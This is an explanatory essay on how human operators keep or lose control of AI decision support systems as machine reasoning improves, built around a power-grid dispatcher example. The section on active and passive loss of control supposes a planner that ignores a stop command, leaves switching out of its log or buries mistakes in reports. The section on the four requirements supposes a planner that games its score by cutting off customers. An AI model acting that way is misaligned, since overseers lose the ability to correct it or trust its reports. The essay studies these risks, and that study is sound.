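# Human operator control of decision support systems as machine reasoning improves

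## Decision support systems, their operators and the growth of machine reasoning

A decision support system is software that gathers or analyses information, or proposes actions, for a person who has to decide. Air traffic controllers, crisis managers and the engineers who run power grids all use these systems. Some are very simple, such as a binary alarm that lights up when a temperature passes its limit. Others rank several courses of action, or recommend one and give reasons. The newest kind is the AI agent, a program that uses one or more AI models to plan a series of steps and carry them out with tools such as a web browser or a remote switch.

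"Operator" here means the person who uses the system, sets its goals in use and has formal authority over the decision (the right to make it), not the company that supplies or deploys the software. The operator and the software form a hybrid system, which one can treat as a single decision-maker because neither half explains the outcome alone. What the software displays, and in what order, affects which options the operator considers, and the operator's requests and approvals affect what the software does next. A thermostat is not hybrid in this sense, since nobody decides anything after setting it.

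In *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, Følstad, Engen and colleagues (2017) argued from three case studies that a machine can gain control without an equal loss to the person operating it. In one, researchers building a system for air traffic management wanted software to take over small scheduling decisions so that controllers could attend to larger tactical ones. In another, crisis managers wanted a system that would fetch the relevant contingency plans by itself, and that they could stop. A machine that does more may therefore let its operator do more too. The evidence is thin, though. Følstad and colleagues spoke to about two dozen people, only six of them end users, and much of what the others described was a hope for systems still under development.

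### A dispatcher and three systems

A power-grid dispatcher is the engineer in a control room who keeps the flow of electricity on every line within its limit. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes the job from inside the French grid company RTE. Dispatchers watch dozens of screens and respond to alarms. When a line comes close to overload, they can reroute power by switching lines in or out, change what power stations produce, draw on batteries, or cut consumption by a few per cent. They mostly look for the remedy by hand, from experience, and test it in a simulator before they act. Switching a line is quick, but starting a power station can take hours, so some remedies work only if the dispatcher thinks of them early.

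A grid dispatcher might face the same emergency with each of three successive systems. A storm has knocked out one line, and its power has shifted to a neighbouring line, which will overload in twenty minutes. The first system sounds an alarm and shows which line is in trouble, leaving the rest to the dispatcher. The second produces a switching plan (open this breaker, close those two, keep the battery in reserve), with reasons and a forecast of the resulting power flows. The dispatcher can change any step, and no switching happens until the dispatcher gives the order. The third also draws up and displays a plan, but carries it out after two minutes unless the dispatcher vetoes it.

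Marot and colleagues argued for something like the second system. They said that dispatchers can no longer supervise everything by eye when the data they need grows by two to three orders of magnitude and their screens offer few indications of what to do. They did not want a fully autonomous grid, because they thought only people could reasonably supply the coordination and accountability such a system needs. Borrowing from the psychology of reasoning, they compared the AI of the time to fast intuition, which recognises patterns and proposes an action, and left slow deliberation to the human, who "remains in charge of final decisions". This division of labour was sensible in 2020, but it rested partly on machines being poor at deliberate reasoning, which is much less true now.

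### Levels of automation and the roles of the user

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) contrasts engineers' older, long-standing practice of giving each task to either a person or a machine with later schemes that allow degrees of automation in between. The classic scale of these degrees comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale's ten levels in the form that most people now use.

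At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers all the alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it acts. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting. It informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 it leaves the person out altogether.

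The step from level 5 to level 6 reverses the default, so that the machine acts if the dispatcher is distracted, where previously nothing would have happened. Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that a single number can be misleading, because automation can apply separately to acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The dispatcher's alarm automates much of the acquisition and analysis, but none of the selection or execution.

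A newer scheme, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sorts agents by what is left for the user to do. Its running example is one agent that helps write a research report, using the same model and tools throughout.

- As an *operator*, the user does the planning and calls on the agent for help, such as a summary or a suggested search.
- As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the work, can edit the agent's plan directly, and can take over at any time.
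- As a *consultant*, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and executes. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no means of taking over.
- As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a missing password, or needs a signature for a consequential action.
- As an *observer*, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

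(The first of these roles uses "operator" in a narrower sense than the usual one. The dispatcher is the operator of all three grid systems, whichever role each of them leaves open.)

The dispatcher's systems fit both scales, with some friction.

| System | Level of automation | User role | If the dispatcher does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1 for the decision itself | Operator | The grid stays as it is |
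| Recommended plan | 4 | Collaborator | The grid stays as it is |
| Plan with veto | 6 | Between approver and observer | The plan goes ahead |

In the second row, the dispatcher counts as a collaborator because he or she can edit the plan. If the screen offered only accept and reject buttons, the dispatcher would be close to an approver, even with no improvement in the software's reasoning. The third system places the dispatcher between an approver, whose consent is required, and an observer, who can only shut the whole system down. Its plans do not need the dispatcher's consent, but the dispatcher can reject individual plans. How useful this veto is depends on whether two minutes are enough to understand the plan. As early as 1983, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

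### Capability and autonomy

Both scales measure autonomy, meaning how much the system does without the operator's approval. Reasoning capability is how hard a problem the system can solve by inference and planning, measured against skilled people. The two often rise together, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. For example, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a simple program with hardly any capability has high autonomy if it runs calculations unattended in the background all day.

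Power grids contain good examples of the second sort. A protective relay disconnects a faulty line in a fraction of a second without an operator's approval, and it does essentially no reasoning. Conversely, the grid company could put the strongest planning model available behind the dispatcher's second system and still require an order for every switch. The company could move from the second system to the third by changing settings, without any improvement in reasoning.

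This separation between capability and autonomy has limits. According to the same essay, capability can influence autonomy because, when information is too complex for the user to follow, involving the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone. Autonomy is still a choice, but keeping it low can then lead to worse decisions. A grid company whose dispatchers keep making good plans worse will feel some pressure to shorten the veto window, and that pressure will grow as the plans improve. A lower level of autonomy also does not guarantee a safer system. In the essay's example, an agent that can earn money unaided poses similar risks to one that needs only a routine click of approval to do so.

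### How fast machine reasoning has grown

The most widely cited measure of growth comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs each model on the tasks, usually six times per task, and fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form,

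P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls off with length, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the probability is one half. To give an idea of the tasks, Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes one that takes human programmers about eight hours: speeding up software for trade executions by writing custom code for graphics processors, without losing any of its functions.

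GPT-2, a model from 2019, managed tasks that take a person about two seconds. On the task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, GPT-4 (released in March 2023) had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) one of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) one of 320 minutes. A correction in March 2026 lowered the recent values by up to a fifth, which is small compared with the overall growth. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, so there are few long tasks to fit a curve to.

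METR stresses that the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can act on its own. Agents usually finish those tasks several times faster than people. The horizon also does not mark a task length below which a system is dependable. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's earlier estimate, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A dispatcher who knew only the average success rate would not know which of these groups the current problem belonged to.

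The same multiple on the time-horizon scale can also represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely changes between about 2 and 30 minutes and climbs steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within that flat range. Later gains were beyond it, which makes them more impressive than the raw multiples suggest.

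In November 2026 METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but work that calls for judgement lagged behind. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

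Figures from real workplaces are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied greatly with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He seems right about the overstatement, because METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, whereas real work draws on context that nobody has written down. But the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which suggests that practical performance is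 improving, although OpenAI is reporting on its own products.

The pace of improvement may have increased. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

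None of these tasks is grid dispatch, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. Dispatchers might notice the change first in switching plans, because a simulator can check whether a plan keeps every line within its limit, and models have improved most on work that can be checked in this way. Deciding whether to keep power on at the hospital or the water works when one must lose it is a matter of judgement. Dispatchers themselves still learn at the usual human rate. Marot and colleagues noted that it can take an operator months to learn what they need to know about a different system.

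The machine half of the hybrid system is improving much faster than the human half, and somebody has to decide how much autonomy to give the machine. Does the operator stay in control, able to set and change the goals and rely on the hybrid system to achieve them? Does the machine keep to the operator's goals, including in situations that the operator did not foresee and can no longer easily check?

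## What operator control is and when it is stable

Much of the writing about people losing control of AI does not define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that somebody desires. Under this definition, humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because they could not win reliably.

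The definition concerns what people can get done, whether or not they direct a machine's every move. Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve it, and allow the two to overlap. The dispatcher, for example, is an entity and also part of the hybrid system that keeps the grid running. Here, "operator control" means the operator's ability to set and change goals and reliably have the hybrid system achieve them. Chin and colleagues' definition is broader because it also covers other entities, such as the grid company, or an AI if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. A company that overrules its dispatchers through software settings may have excellent control of its grid while the dispatchers have very little.

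Control also varies from goal to goal. Chin and colleagues define a function f(g, s) that equals "yes" when g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it. Someone is in control of g if they have at least one system s available for which f(g, s) is "yes". A dispatcher may therefore control whether the lines stay within their limits without controlling which breakers open, or the reverse. How reliable the system must be depends on the context, and whoever sets the goal has to decide.

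### The four requirements

Chin and colleagues argue that control requires setting and resetting goals, a working control loop, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and subsystems whose goals fit the main one.

The dispatcher's goals come in levels. The broad goal is to keep homes and hospitals supplied, a narrower one is to relieve the overloaded line, and the narrowest is to open a particular breaker. If the breaker jams, the dispatcher has to drop that goal and relieve the line another way, perhaps by drawing on the battery. Chin and colleagues illustrate the failure to drop a narrow goal with a tourist who refuses to leave a blocked road, misses the flight and loses the whole holiday. A planning system that could not accept a new goal halfway through a switching sequence would similarly put the supply to homes and hospitals at risk.

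The control loop is a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. Instruments measure the power flows, the dispatcher or the software chooses an action, the breakers carry it out, and the instruments measure what changed. A fault at any point can break the loop. On Air France Flight 447, ice temporarily blocked the airspeed sensors, and the unreliable readings ultimately led to a loss of control. Deciding also depends on a good model of the system being regulated, a principle that Chin and colleagues take from the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby. In a hybrid system the dispatcher arguably needs two such models, one of the grid and one of the software. If the company installs a stronger planner overnight, the dispatcher's idea of when to trust it may be wrong the next morning.

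The capacity requirement comes from Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a system's range of responses must match the range of disturbances it faces. A heater that copes with ordinary winters lacks the variety for a blizzard because it can't produce enough heat, and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year lacks variety because it responds too rarely. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will actually do. If company policy forbids a dispatcher to use a battery, the battery adds to intrinsic variety but not to effective variety. The number of simultaneous disturbances also matters. A dispatcher who can handle any one of fifty alarms may be helpless when all fifty sound together, and software that reasons quickly could help a great deal here.

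Finally, the subsystems' goals need to be aligned with the operator's, but only where they affect what the operator is trying to achieve. A driver's wish to learn the guitar doesn't matter to a delivery company. But if the driver's bonus depends on scanning each parcel at the right address, the driver could earn it by scanning the parcels and then keeping them, which does matter. Similarly, if developers score a planner only on how rarely lines exceed their limits, it could do very well by cutting off customers at the first sign of trouble.

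Alignment and variety often conflict. If the company forbids the planner ever to cut consumption, it prevents one kind of mistake but also rules out the only remedy that might work on the worst night of the year. The requirements also overlap, as Chin and colleagues admit. One can blame the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on a rubber seal that could not cope with the cold (too little variety) or on NASA's pressure to launch often (a misaligned goal). The four requirements are therefore more useful for finding problems than for classifying accidents.

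### Meaningful human control

A different account came out of the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but engineers and policy-makers had no detailed theory of what this meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) based one on an idea from the philosophy of free will, that people control their actions when those actions respond to reasons in the right way. It proposed two necessary conditions for this kind of control.

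- *Tracking*: the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation.

They did not think it was enough to have a person "in the loop". Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is present, and even causes the outcome, but may lack the information or options to influence what matters. A person who makes a real causal contribution can also lack meaningful control if he or she cannot judge what the system can do. They were largely concerned with responsibility. It is unfair for the law to blame a dispatcher for a blackout that he or she had no real chance of preventing, and a court may find that blame hard to enforce.

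### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) look for a project to carry out, and each may or may not learn what the projects are worth. The principal can always overrule the agent, but some projects are so bad that she would never pick one blindly. If she has not learned what they are worth and the agent proposes one, her best choice is to accept it, which gives the agent real authority without formal authority.

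Let E be the probability that the principal becomes informed and e the probability that the agent does. B is what the principal gains from her favourite project, and α, the congruence between the two, is the fraction of B that she can expect from the agent's favourite. Her expected payoff is

u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of informing herself, which climbs ever more steeply as E rises. The first term covers the cases in which she knows enough to choose for herself, and the second those in which she rubber-stamps.

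In this setting, the dispatcher is the model's principal, the planning software is the agent, and α is the value to the dispatcher of the plan the software ranks first. Suppose that α is 0.8 and that the dispatcher understands the situation half the time. If the software's chance of finding a good plan rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of cases in which the dispatcher accepts its plan without understanding the situation, (1 − E)·e, rises from 25% to 45%, even though the dispatcher has not changed. The dispatcher also has less incentive to study the situation, because the derivative of the payoff with respect to E, B·(1 − α·e), falls from 0.6B to 0.28B. Even a conscientious dispatcher with other things to do would then study each plan less, which would shift more real authority to the software.

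This model is simple, and software differs from a human subordinate. Aghion and Tirole's agent works harder when the boss cannot overrule him, which is one of their main reasons for delegating formal authority. Software's effort does not depend on its authority, so the case for letting it act without approval must rest on another reason, such as speed. But several conditions that they say increase a subordinate's real authority, including an overloaded superior and an urgent decision, are normal in a control room during a storm.

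### Where the accounts disagree

Suppose a dispatcher approves all of the software's plans unread during a storm, the plans are excellent, and no customer loses power. Aghion and Tirole would say that the software had real authority all night. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the dispatcher may still have been in control of the goal of keeping the power on, provided that he or she could have changed that goal and the good result was not luck. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, control depends on whether the software could respond to the relevant moral reasons and whether the outcome traces back to a suitable person, who could be an engineer rather than the dispatcher.

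The accounts also differ on cases where things go badly. Suppose a dispatcher understands everything and makes every decision, but the grid has too few lines to survive the storm. The dispatcher has real authority and may meet the conditions for responsibility, but is not in control of keeping the power on by Chin and colleagues' definition, because no available system could reliably do it. Chin and colleagues also say that someone can be in control whether or not the goal is good, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include moral reasons in their tracking condition.

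The goal-based definition seems the best starting point for the operator's case, because it does not count every task the machine takes over as a loss of control. A shepherd, for example, controls the flock through a dog without directing each sheep. But the definition can overstate the operator's control when results are good, because they look the same whether or not the operator could have changed course. Who holds real authority is a useful warning sign in such cases.

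### Three hard cases

**A veto without information.** The dispatcher has two minutes to veto a plan, and the screen shows a list of breaker numbers with no forecast. The dispatcher still has formal authority, but E is close to zero, so the software has real authority whenever it has a plan to offer. The veto is even less useful than in Aghion and Tirole's model, where doing nothing has a known payoff of zero. On the grid, doing nothing lets the line overload, so a blind veto may cause the failure it was meant to prevent. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the sensing part of the loop has failed for the dispatcher and there is too little time to respond. The dispatcher does not control the choice of plan. There is good reason to say that he or she does not control the larger goal either, because it depends entirely on software that the dispatcher cannot correct.

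Before the storm season, another dispatcher writes rules for the planner: hospitals and the water works keep their supply, the battery never falls below 30%, and the planner must ask before cutting off any district. During the storm, this dispatcher approves every plan immediately. Aghion and Tirole would again say the software has real authority over each plan, but they mention that a principal may increase congruence through rules that restrict what subordinates can do. The tracking condition might hold, since the planner responds to reasons the dispatcher gave it, and the tracing condition might hold too.

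This dispatcher has a good claim to be in control as long as the rules fit the situation. Suppose a clinic with patients on ventilators has opened since spring and is not on the list. To stay in control, the dispatcher must be able to notice the gap and add the clinic before the planner cuts its power. If approval has become so automatic that nobody would notice, the rules preserve only the control the dispatcher had in spring. If the company's engineers wrote the rules, the system could meet both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions while the dispatcher controlled nothing important.

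Suppose the planner finds forty workable plans and shows the dispatcher three, with full and undistorted forecasts. The dispatcher chooses freely, but all three plans cut power to the same industrial estate. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent similarly decides which of the payoffs he knows to report to the principal, who then chooses using those and whatever she knows herself. A dispatcher with no other source of information can exercise authority only within the list.

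A short list is reasonable, because nobody can read forty plans in twenty minutes. The dispatcher's causal share is how much of the choice the list leaves open, which we can measure with entropy. Control depends more on whether the list responds to the dispatcher's goals. If the dispatcher asks the planner to keep the industrial estate supplied and it returns three new plans, the software is searching on the dispatcher's behalf. If it returns the same three although others would meet that goal better, or if the dispatcher cannot find out that the estate could have kept its power, the software has decided whether the estate keeps its power, however carefully the dispatcher compares the remaining options.

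### Active and passive loss of control

Official definitions of losing control tend to focus on the AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote two in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report describes AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A dispatcher who cannot correct the planner for a week, until an engineer repairs the interface, has lost control by the first definition but probably not by the second. Chin and colleagues' definition is broader than either, because people can lose control of what they care about without any AI gaining control.

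Barrett and colleagues also relay the International AI Safety Report's distinction between *active* loss of control, in which the AI behaves in ways that undermine human control, and *passive* loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. A planner that kept switching after the dispatcher pressed stop, or left some of its switching out of the log, would be a case of active loss. If the stop button works but the dispatcher, after two hundred good plans, no longer opens the forecasts, the loss is passive. Passive loss doesn't imply laziness, since the dispatcher in the economic model reduced the effort for sensible reasons, and a company can produce the same result by doubling the number of lines per dispatcher.

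The two kinds of loss call for different remedies. Corrigibility, a lasting disposition in the system to accept correction, protects against active loss but doesn't help if the dispatcher never issues a correction. An attentive dispatcher with plenty of time may still be powerless if the software conceals what it is doing. The two kinds can also combine, for instance if software hides its mistakes in reports so dull that people stop reading them.

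Passive loss can occur without any malfunction. Barrett and colleagues use a safety engineering method that treats an accident as a failure to keep a whole system within its safety constraints, which can happen even when every component, including the AI, behaves as its designers intended. However, they looked mainly at simple control structures and left controllers that combine a human and an AI for later work, so their list of causes may miss some that are specific to hybrid systems.

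### When control is stable

An operator may be in control today and lose it next month, without anyone changing the operator's formal authority. "Stable control" here means control for which the answers to three questions are favourable:

1. Does the operator's control recover after an error?
2. Does it persist when the machine becomes more capable and the operator does not?
3. Does using the system strengthen the operator's later control, or at least not weaken it?

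The term and this combination of questions are a convention adopted here. Chin and colleagues discuss how people regain control and how failures spread, but they do not define stability in this way. The closest formal treatment is Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, who apply the mathematics of control systems to conversations and other interactions between people and AI. They define safety, meaning that a person's critical needs continue to be met at all times, and not operator control. Their account is still useful because it treats the person as something that changes during the interaction. In simplified notation,

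h(t+1) = F(h(t), m(t), a(t), o(t)),

where h is the person's internal state (beliefs and intentions), m is what the machine does, a is what the person does, and o is whatever else the person observes. The machine's internal state and the outside world have similar equations. Each output can therefore affect both the present decision and the person who will make the next one.

**Recovery.** Chin and colleagues give the example of a lorry driver who skids on a wet road and may straighten out and arrive on time, or may crash and never arrive. A small loss of control can therefore stay small or defeat every larger goal. The outcome may be decided before anyone notices an error. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that an action can break no rule at the time and still make a later failure unavoidable, as when a car accelerates towards stationary traffic ahead. On the grid, a plan that drains the battery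 at six o'clock may keep every line within its limit. If a second line fails at seven and the nearest spare power station takes three hours to start, the dispatcher can understand the mistake fully and still be unable to correct it.

They propose a safety filter with three parts: a fallback policy designed only to avoid disaster, a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still work after the machine's next action, and a rule that replaces the action if it would not. They prove that an interaction that starts in a safe state stays safe, whatever the machine's ordinary policy, under two strong assumptions: the monitor predicts correctly, and the person behaves within the limits that the designers assumed. When they wrote, engineers had built such filters only for physical systems with well-understood laws of motion, such as vehicles. A grid is closer to such a system than a conversation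 is, but the behavior of a tired dispatcher is not.

A filter of this kind could also keep people safe without leaving the operator in control. The machine looks for a policy that avoids failure even under the worst behaviour the person might plausibly show, so the person is treated mathematically as a source of disturbance. A machine that ignored the dispatcher altogether could pass this test. One could adapt the framework by counting as a failure any state in which the dispatcher can no longer change the goals. The machine would then have to recognise such states, but a dispatcher who has stopped understanding the plans presses the approve button in the same way as one who understands them. Bajcsy and Fisac concede that an AI may not be able to detect some harms to a person's inner state.

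**Persistence.** The calculation from Aghion and Tirole's formula suggests that an operator's control will often not persist by default, because a better machine reduces the benefit of being informed. But a better machine could also make it easier to be informed. A planner might explain why it rejected the obvious remedy, or point out the one assumption on which the plan depends. In the model this lowers the marginal cost of information, and the dispatcher's optimal effort rises again if that cost falls by more than the benefit does. Whether control persists therefore depends partly on what developers do with the extra capability. If they use it only to find better plans, and not to make plans easier to understand, real authority will probably move to the machine.

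**Later control.** Using a system can strengthen or weaken an operator's ability to control it later. Chin and colleagues note that few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but people are better at lighting fires because they can buy matches. Losing a skill does not reduce control if the replacement is dependable and the old skill is no longer needed. They contrast this with the fintech company Klarna, which reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna reduced its workforce, then admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again. A grid company would find it much harder to recover by hiring during a storm.

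Records of past performance may not show whether an operator's control is strengthening or weakening. Two dispatchers who each approved two hundred plans last month have identical logs, even if only one of them asked to see the rejected alternatives and learned where the planner goes wrong. The company could test each dispatcher's control by repeating a storm scenario in its training simulator every few months, using the newest planner. The scenario would include a deliberate error in one plan and a change of goal halfway through, and the company would record whether the dispatcher catches the error and gets the new goal carried out.

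## The operator's share of the decision as the system improves

A dispatcher who gets a better planner has good reason to follow it more often. An argument from two premises concludes that this costs the dispatcher control:

1. An operator has real control only if the operator's own judgement affects what happens.
2. The better the machine's judgement is compared with the operator's, the less weight the operator should give to his or her own.
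3. So an operator who makes good use of a better machine has less effect on what happens, and less real control.

Under some conditions, ordinary statistics implies that an operator's forecast should get less weight as the system improves, even if the operator is as accurate as before. Suppose a dispatcher and the software each forecast the load on a line, their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The most accurate combined forecast weights each one by the inverse of its error variance. If both are typically wrong by 10 megawatts, each gets half the weight. If the software's typical error falls to 5 megawatts while the dispatcher's stays at 10, the dispatcher's weight falls to 20%. If the software's error falls to 2 megawatts, the dispatcher's weight is about 4%.

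The operator's judgement is often not independent of the system's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgements may be correlated because both rely on the same data and assumptions, so agreement between them confirms little. A dispatcher who reads the same instruments as the software, only less precisely, should get no weight. The statistical argument also assumes that the dispatcher and the software have the same priorities. A dispatcher who gives hospitals higher priority than the planner does has a reason to overrule the software even when its forecasts are excellent.

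The claim about control is harder to assess, because "judgement" can mean an opinion about one switching plan or about the aims that all the plans serve. The best-known attempt to quantify the operator's contribution is about individual decisions.

### Measuring the share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from the premise that meaningful control requires a person to have some causal responsibility for the outcome. Let X be the operator's choice (to switch a line or leave it, say) and Y the system's recommendation. If the operator has the final say, the operator's causal share is

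share = H(X|Y) / H(X), where H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y).

H is Shannon's entropy, −Σ p·log₂ p, which measures in bits how unpredictable something is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. H(X) is how unpredictable the operator's choice is to someone who has not seen the recommendation, and H(X|Y) is how unpredictable it remains to someone who has. The share is 1 if the recommendation doesn't help to predict the choice, and 0 if it lets someone predict the choice with certainty.

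Suppose that switching and leaving are equally likely, and that the operator follows the system 90% of the time whichever it recommends. Each of the two ways of agreeing has a probability of 45%, and each of the two ways of disagreeing has a probability of 5%, so H(X,Y) is 1.47 bits. H(X) and H(Y) are one bit each, which leaves the operator a share of 47%. The share is about 97% if the operator follows the system 60% of the time, and about 8% if the operator follows it 99% of the time. The share therefore falls slowly at first as the operator follows the system more often, then very fast as the rate approaches 100%.

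The share also depends on how predictable the operator's choices were before seeing the recommendation, not just on the rate of agreement. If the system recommends switching in only a tenth of cases, an operator who follows it 99% of the time has a share of about 16%. The formula also works for more than two options, as with the planner that finds forty workable plans and shows the dispatcher three. If all forty are chosen equally often over many storms, and the dispatcher is equally likely to pick any of the three shown, the share is log₂ 3 / log₂ 40, or about 30%.

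Douer and Meyer predict how the share changes by combining the formula with signal detection theory, which describes how well someone can tell a real signal from noise. Signals and noise produce overlapping bell curves of readings, and an observer's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. An observer with a d′ of zero is guessing. Douer and Meyer assume a rational operator who knows how good the system is, has independent information and weighs mistakes the same way as the system's designers. They prove that this operator's share falls whenever the system's sensitivity rises, and approaches zero as the system becomes far more sensitive than the operator.

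The worked example is a weapon system that has to distinguish targets from harmless objects. The operator's share drops below 20% once the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when it is three times as sensitive. It makes no difference whether the system waits for approval or only allows a veto, because the operator makes the same choice from the same information. This result holds only if time is ignored, and time matters a great deal to a dispatcher who has two minutes to veto a decision.

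### What people do with a better machine

The proofs describe an ideal operator. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students in Tel Aviv who acted as factory inspectors. Each student saw a rectangle on a screen and had to accept or reject it. Defective items were taller on average, but the two groups overlapped, so height alone could not reliably identify a defect. A red or green square also showed how a classification system had classified the item.

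Half the students had a hard version of the task, with a sensitivity of 1, and half had an easier one, with a sensitivity of 2.3. Every student worked with two systems, a weak one that classified 69% of items correctly (a sensitivity of 1) and a strong one that classified 87% correctly (a sensitivity of 2.3). The students did 100 rounds with each system, the first 50 mainly for practice, and learned after every round whether they were right.

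| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Optimal share | Measured share | Best joint sensitivity | Measured joint sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

For the students with the hard task, moving from the weak system to the strong one cut the optimal share from 69% to 12%, but the measured share fell only from 77% to 46%. The strong system raised their joint sensitivity from 1.1 to 2.0, but the system alone had a sensitivity of 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square. Douer and Meyer think these students overestimated their own ability. The students did notice their contribution shrinking, and their ratings of it closely followed the measured share.

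So the argument describes what a good operator should do more accurately than it describes what people do. When working with a much better machine, the students gave up some of their share of the decision but kept far more than was useful. However, the task was very simple, and most of the students were studying engineering. They also had immediate feedback, which a dispatcher who rejects a plan may never get, because nobody finds out what the rejected plan would have done.

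In a second experiment, 30 students with a sensitivity of 1 used two systems that were equally sensitive (2.3) but had different thresholds for raising the alarm. One threshold suited the students' payoffs. The other was so low that the system flagged about 80% of all items, including roughly two thirds of the sound ones. The students' share of the decision was 85% with the low-threshold system and 43% with the other. With the low-threshold system, the joint sensitivity of student and system was 1.0, no better than the students' alone. The students did nearly all the deciding because the threshold suited their payoffs so poorly that the warnings were of little use. It would therefore be a mistake to aim for a high share, since a grid company could raise its dispatchers' share by installing a worse planner.

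### Two judges who always agree

If a dispatcher and a planner are both perfect and assess each emergency independently, they will always reach the same answer. The planner's output then completely predicts the dispatcher's choice, so the dispatcher's share of the decision is zero. A colleague who approves every plan without looking also has a share of zero. But if a fault corrupts the planner, the perfect dispatcher will reject its first bad plan, while the colleague will approve it.

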